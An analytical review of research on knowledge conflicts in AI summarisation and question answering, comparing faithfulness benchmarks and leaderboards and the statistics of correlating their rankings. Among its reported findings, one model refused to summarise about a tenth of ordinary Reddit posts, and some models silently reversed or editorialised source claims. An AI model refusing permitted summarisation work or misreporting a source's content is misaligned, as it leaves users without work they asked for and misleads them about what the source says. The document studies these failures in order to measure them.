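| BART, all weights trained | 36.4 | 2.1 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| BART, adapters | 35.1 | 1.7 | 12.8% | 6.7% |
| BART, last layer only | 32.6 | 4.7 | 11.6% | 4.6% |
| PEGASUS | 38.3 | 8.5 | 4.6% | – |

Among the three versions of BART, those with higher benchmark scores made more errors, but PEGASUS had the highest score and made the fewest errors with Asian names. Ladhak and colleagues attribute PEGASUS's low error rate to copying. That explanation does not fit the adapter version of BART, which copied less than fully trained BART but made about half as many errors. Training fewer weights may have given the adapter version less opportunity to learn to add details, as XSum's summaries do.

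Researchers still use this dataset. *AdvSumm* (2025), which proposes a training method for reducing bias in summaries, uses it to test whether a model infers nationality from a name.

### Real posts containing misinformation

Besides their controlled pairs, Zahraei and colleagues used 328 health-misinformation posts from Reddit. They discarded posts under 150 characters and cut those over 300 to that length, which left an average of 38 words. Seven models summarised each post. The next table shows the percentage of summaries that the judge called unfaithful when the models were asked directly, without being told to reason first. The last column gives the percentage left after subtracting hedged summaries, which only weaken the claim.

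| Model | Unfaithful | Hedged | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7 | 28.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.6 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 43.0 | 31.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.0 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 26.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 37.2 | 24.1 | 13.1 |

The posts have no counterparts that make true claims in the same style, so these rates are not conflict gaps. They also do not establish a lower bound on how often training overrides the source, although Zahraei and colleagues treat them as one. A model might write "the user claims" about any medical statement by a stranger on Reddit, true or false, and a careful human summariser might do the same. The truncation may also cause some failures by removing the end of a post's argument. The study would need accurate health posts of similar length and tone to separate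 these effects from disagreement with the claim.

Counting hedged summaries as faithful would lower the failure rates to between 5% and 19%. The remaining failures include refusals, added judgements such as "falsely", and summaries that treat the post as satire or fiction. Llama-3.1 8B refused to summarise 10.7% of the posts. Silent reversals, the most serious failure in the controlled pairs, almost vanished, with only two in 4,592 responses (including those in which the model reasoned first). Zahraei and colleagues suggest that claims in informal posts are worded less forcefully than those in the institutional templates, so models soften them instead of reversing them.

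The controlled results also poorly predicted how individual models would do on the posts. Llama-3.1 8B reported more of the opposing documents acceptably than any other finished model, but it had the second-highest failure rate on the posts, after DeepSeek-V3.2. Llama-3.1 70B did much worse than the 8B version on opposing documents but better on the posts, where it had the fewest failures other than hedging.

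Reasoning before summarising lowered the average failure rate on the posts from about 41% to 30.5%, whereas in the controlled experiment it made Claude and Llama-3.1 70B less faithful to opposing documents. That improvement ranged from 26 points for Gemma-3 12B to about one point for Claude. Llama-3.1 8B improved by only two points because refusals largely replaced its hedging. The comparison between the two experiments is approximate for Claude, since the posts went to Sonnet 4.5 and the controlled documents to Sonnet 4.6.

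### Real and synthetic conflicts in question answering

The most direct challenge to results from edited documents comes from question answering, not summarisation. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) took questions that a model answered wrongly without a passage, then supplied the real passage containing the right answer. This reversed the usual design, used by Longpre and colleagues, of altering the passages for questions a model had answered correctly. Kortukov and colleagues also removed cases in which the model's answer did not contradict the passage.

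In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, a model's original answer was that Nikola Tesla had contracted malaria in 1873, but the passage gave the disease as cholera. Across six datasets, Llama-2 7B kept its original answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, Mistral-7B in 0.1% to 3.3% and Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. On NewsQA, where Longpre and colleagues had found rates of up to 75%, Llama-2 7B kept its answer in 0.8% of cases. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents "is not a significant practical problem".

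However, Llama-2 7B and Mixtral-8x7B each replaced their original answer with a different wrong one about 21% of the time on average. These errors come from problems with reading or answer marking more than from memory, but a user would still receive a wrong answer.

The low rates may also be due more to the weakness of the model's beliefs than to the use of real documents. Llama-2 7B's answers conflicted with the passage on 82% of the NewsQA questions. Many of these questions concern details of a particular news story, which the model could only guess without the article, and a passage can easily override a guess. An outdated belief about who is president is probably harder to override, because the training data may have repeated it thousands of times.

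Sun and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Their plausible contradictions also came from existing passages, but they kept only beliefs that a model expressed consistently. Every model they tested answered less accurately from a passage that contradicted its belief than from one that agreed with it. Their task differed in that it was multiple choice and required an explanation, but the result still shows that models don't always follow a passage just because it is real.

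Kortukov and colleagues also found that real documents often mention the model's wrong answer in another role, a problem that tests using name-swapping miss. For example, a passage about the Super Bowl 50 halftime show named Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model answered "Beyoncé". Llama-2 7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when that answer appeared in the passage.

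To test whether the mention caused the error, the researchers added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On the SQuAD dataset, the share of cases in which Llama-2 7B kept its wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Hiding the wrong answer where it occurred naturally in the passage had a smaller effect, lowering that share by at most about two points for any model.

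News articles about a new officeholder often name the previous one, and a model may mistakenly use the old name in its summary. A program that replaces a name throughout an article leaves no mention of the original, so it removes this source of error. Tests on edited articles may therefore miss some failures that real articles would cause, even if they exaggerate others.

Sun and colleagues also cite Hagström et al. (2024) as evidence that findings from synthetic data may not carry over to real-world use. Hagström et al. did not test summarisation either. Together with the results on real passages, their study is a reason to repeat summarisation experiments with real documents, but it does not show how large the conflict gap would be.

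### Outdated answers in everyday use

When an AI assistant names a former prime minister as the current one, it may have answered from memory without consulting any source. It may also have found an old article and reported it faithfully, in which case the search was at fault. The error shows a knowledge conflict, with the model's memory overriding its source, only if the assistant read a current article and still gave the old name.

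In audits of AI assistants, such as those by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an outdated name in an answer is evidence of a failure under knowledge conflict only if the auditors know what text the model received. A link in the answer is weaker evidence than that text, because the assistant may have used only a search extract from the linked page. Kortukov and colleagues avoided the problem by always supplying a passage that contained the correct answer, so their low failure rates do not cover searches that return outdated or irrelevant pages.

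An auditor who suspects a knowledge conflict can paste the full current article into the prompt and ask for a summary. If the summary still uses the old name, the error isn't due to a missing source. Repeating the request would show whether the error is consistent, and searching the article for the old name would show whether the model might have confused two people in the text.

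## Comparing model rankings across leaderboards

Comparing a summarisation leaderboard with a knowledge-conflict leaderboard could show whether models that summarise ordinary articles faithfully also follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. The models on a leaderboard differ far more than the four versions of PEGASUS that Song and colleagues compared, which should make any relationship easier to detect. But the same models have to appear on both leaderboards, and each ranking has to be reasonably accurate.

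### Summarisation leaderboards

Vectara has run its hallucination leaderboard since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which took its articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail. The median article had 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer. Each model had to write a concise summary based only on the article. A model's score was the share of its summaries that Vectara's HHEM detector flagged as containing hallucinations. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models.

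Vectara left out articles with objectionable or explicit content because models might refuse to summarise them. This probably removed some safety-related claims, the kind that produced the largest conflict gaps in the study by Zahraei and colleagues.

Vectara has since launched a harder version, aimed at models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the new version uses more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and Vectara last updated it in May 2026. Vectara does not publish the articles, which makes them less likely to leak into training data but also prevents outsiders from checking how many contradict what a model has learned.

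Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, built a second leaderboard, FaithJudge. Before its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades a new summary, it is given other models' summaries of the same article with the errors that human annotators marked in them. Only 222 of the test's 511 items are summaries. The rest are 139 questions about passages and 150 descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

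This mixture affects the results. Llama-3.1 8B has an overall hallucination rate of 28.4%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. On the summaries alone, the gap is smaller, at 23.0% for Llama and 19.8% for GPT-4o. Most of the overall difference comes from the business descriptions, where Llama made errors in 77 of 150. Among the twelve models on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall rate, at 6.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B has the highest, at 20.7%.

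FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model's responses contain only information supported by a long document. It combines verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in case one of them favours its own output. The claim-checking site Lenz quotes early scores of 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 82.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 80.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first score has a 1.8-point margin of error, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

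### FaithEval's false science passages

The best-known test of how models handle knowledge conflicts is *FaithEval*, which Si and colleagues used to check their trained models. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) built its counterfactual task from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, GPT-4o wrote that wood is magnetic, citing centuries of scientific observation and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

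A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked that each passage supported the chosen answer and no other, and a program checked that the words of the answer appeared in the passage. About 1,000 questions remained. Only 68.9% of the passages contained the answer as an exact phrase, but most models still did much worse on that subset than they did without a passage.

The model is instructed to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and a response counts as correct if it contains the answer the passage supports. GPT-4o gave the scientifically correct answer 96.3% of the time without a passage, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when the passage was false. People scored 95% on a sample of the questions, so the passages are clear enough for a careful reader.

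FaithEval has no matching passages that support the true answer, so the drop of almost 49 points is not a conflict gap as Song and colleagues or Zahraei and colleagues measured it. Some of GPT-4o's errors may come from reading a long passage with irrelevant paragraphs. The single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish a model that returned to the scientific answer from one that picked another wrong option.

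FaithEval also has two larger tasks. In one, about 2,400 passages lack the information needed to answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In the other, about 1,500 questions come with documents that contradict each other, and the model should reply "conflict". A published FaithEval score may therefore be a weak measure of how a model handles knowledge conflicts. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite, uses all three tasks, and the counterfactual questions make up only about a fifth of the total. Chen and colleagues use 3,900 questions from the other two tasks and leave out the counterfactual ones.

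### Easier summaries, difficult contradictions

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews both kinds of test and describes summarisation as "somewhat saturated" for the most advanced models, meaning that their scores have little room to improve. On Vectara's leaderboard in December 2024, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, Llama-3.1-405B 3.9%, Llama-3.3-70B 4.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 5.4%. Only much smaller models did badly, with rates of 27.8% for a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma and 25.2% for a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

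Researchers have found that models still struggle with passages that contradict widely accepted facts, such as those in FaithEval. They attribute this to developers prioritising accuracy about the world, which conflicts with the instruction to follow the passage. A model can therefore do very well on a summarisation consistency benchmark but badly on FaithEval.

However, Bang and colleagues report each benchmark's results separately, and a difference in difficulty between benchmarks doesn't show whether their scores correlate. If every model lost exactly 50 points on false passages, the test would be hard for all of them but their ranking would not change.

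Ming and colleagues claim that high accuracy on the original passages does not correlate with high accuracy on unanswerable versions, from which the answer has been removed. Their example is Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, which scored 75.8% on the original passages, close to the best score of 80.1%, but only 7.4% on the unanswerable ones. One model is not enough to establish a lack of correlation, and this model's score depends on how answers are marked. It rose to 25.3% when they also accepted phrases other than "unknown". Those phrases include the word "not", which could also appear in a wrong answer, so the true figure is probably between the two.

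### Models that appear on both sides

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released by 10 September 2024. The next table lists those that also appear in the FaithJudge results or among the seven models whose Vectara rates are quoted in *HalluLens*. The FaithJudge percentages are calculated from its published counts for summaries.

| Model | Vectara, December 2024 | FaithJudge, summaries only | Same release as in FaithEval? |
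|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 23.0% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 19.8% | Not in FaithJudge; unclear for Vectara |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | – | Unclear |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 20.3% | Unclear |

The releases matter because companies update a model without changing its name. FaithJudge used the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024, which came out after Ming and colleagues had finished collecting models. Only Llama-3.1-8B is certain to be the same model in both places, and a single model cannot give a correlation. Even ignoring differences between releases, each leaderboard shares only three model names with FaithEval. The usual formula for a correlation's confidence interval divides by √(*n* − 3), so it does not work for three models. As of October 2026, these figures do not support any estimate of the correlation.

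A larger comparison should be possible, because Vectara's original leaderboard covered so many models that it probably included most of FaithEval's 18. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard* preserves a copy from 12 August 2025. Anyone using it would still have to match the model releases across the two sources, and the models compared would now be at least two years old.

GPT-4o has a lower hallucination rate than Llama-3.1-8B on both summarisation leaderboards, but in the experiment by Zahraei and colleagues its conflict gap was nearly three times as large. This is a reason not to assume that the model that leads in summarisation will also lead under conflict. It is not evidence of a negative correlation, since two models can easily fall in either order by chance.

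An older paper, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024), tested 20 open models on both summarisation and knowledge conflicts. It used XSum and CNN/DailyMail for summarisation, and the altered passages of NQ-Swap and the unusual proverb endings of MemoTrap for knowledge conflicts. But it scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which does not measure consistency with the article, so a correlation between these scores would not show whether factual consistency predicts how a model handles knowledge conflicts.

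Hong and colleagues also average these tasks with several others into one "faithfulness" score, which can hide opposite trends. In the GPT-Neo family, this score rose from 32.1 for the smallest model to 34.3 for the largest, but the smallest model was the most accurate on the instruction-following tasks, which include MemoTrap. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the larger models relying more on memorised text.

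### A narrow range of scores

Even a complete comparison could make a strong relationship look weak. One reason is that the leading models have very similar summarisation scores. If *r* is the correlation across a wide range of models, and *u* is the spread of scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the full range, then we should expect the narrower group to have a correlation of

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

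The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. The seven Vectara rates in *HalluLens* have a standard deviation of 11.1 points, which falls to 1.5 without the two small models, so *u* is about 0.13. If the correlation across the full range were 0.8, we would expect a correlation of only about 0.17 among the five larger models. Including small models would make the relationship easier to see, but a customer choosing between the leading models would still learn little from their order.

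FaithEval's other two tasks, which use unanswerable and inconsistent passages, show the same effect in real results. The rank correlation between them, calculated from the 17 models with published scores on both, is 0.75, but it is 0.33 among the eight models that did best on unanswerable passages. Google's Gemma-2 27B, for example, ranks third of the 17 at detecting that a passage lacks the answer, but twelfth at detecting that two documents disagree.

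### Measurement noise

Chance errors also weaken a correlation. A leaderboard tests each model on a limited number of articles, and its detector makes mistakes, so a second run with new articles would give somewhat different scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If it is 1, the scores contain no noise. The expected correlation is

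observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

The FaithJudge counts give a rough idea of the reliability of a summarisation score. The twelve models in the paper by Tamber and colleagues have hallucination rates on summaries between 14.0% and 25.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If each verdict were an independent draw, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so

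reliability = 1 − 2.5² / 3.4² = 0.46.

The real figure may be higher because all the models summarised the same articles, including the difficult ones. But this calculation leaves out consistent mistakes by the judge.

Suppose that the reliability is 0.5 for the summarisation score and 0.7 for the conflict score. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as

0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.47.

With 18 models, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.77. A study of all the models in FaithEval could therefore find a correlation barely distinguishable from zero even if the two abilities were closely related. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.47 would require about 33 independent models. Noise also matters more when the models' scores span a narrow range, because the real differences between models are smaller while the chance errors stay about the same.

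Tamber and colleagues also compared the leaderboards with FaithBench's human annotations of ten models' summaries. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human ranking, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. A random ordering would reverse about 22 or 23. The comparison may be too harsh on HHEM, because it was one of the detectors whose disagreements decided which articles went into FaithBench. FaithJudge also had the advantage of being given annotated summaries of the same articles.

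Some errors are systematic, so noise corrections cannot remove them. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries from Command R, Mistral and Qwen models than the annotators marked as containing unwanted hallucinations. It also passed 50 of 84 summaries whose additions the annotators labelled benign, which favours models that often add true facts from memory.

### Related models and different tasks

The intervals above treat each model as an independent case, but FaithEval's 18 models come from only seven developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. Hong and colleagues found that their results clustered more by model family than by whether a model was base or fine-tuned. If each developer counted as one case, the interval around a correlation of 0.47 would run from about −0.43 to 0.90.

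One model family can also account for much of a correlation. The three Phi models are the lowest ranked of the 17 on both unanswerable and inconsistent passages. Without them, the rank correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.56. A better analysis would compare models within each family as well as across families, or use only one model from each family.

The tasks differ in ways that could change the ranking. A model can leave a doubtful claim out of a summary and remain faithful, but it must accept or reject the claim in a multiple-choice question. It can also do well at summarisation by copying, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary news story is also much less likely to contradict a model's strong priors than a passage claiming that wood is magnetic.

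Small changes to the prompt can affect models unequally. Ming and colleagues took questions whose passages contained no conflict and added an instruction to report conflicting information. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. On a leaderboard where the top models are a point or two apart, a change of that size could reorder them.

Newer benchmarks have begun to test models on paired inputs. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) introduces PFaithBench, which asks each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a passage that does not. It includes counterfactual passages, but the pairs mainly test whether a model abstains when it should, and the task is question answering, not summarisation. A summarisation leaderboard could adapt the idea by using paired documents like those of Zahraei and colleagues,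 and report a consistency score and a conflict gap for the same release of each model.
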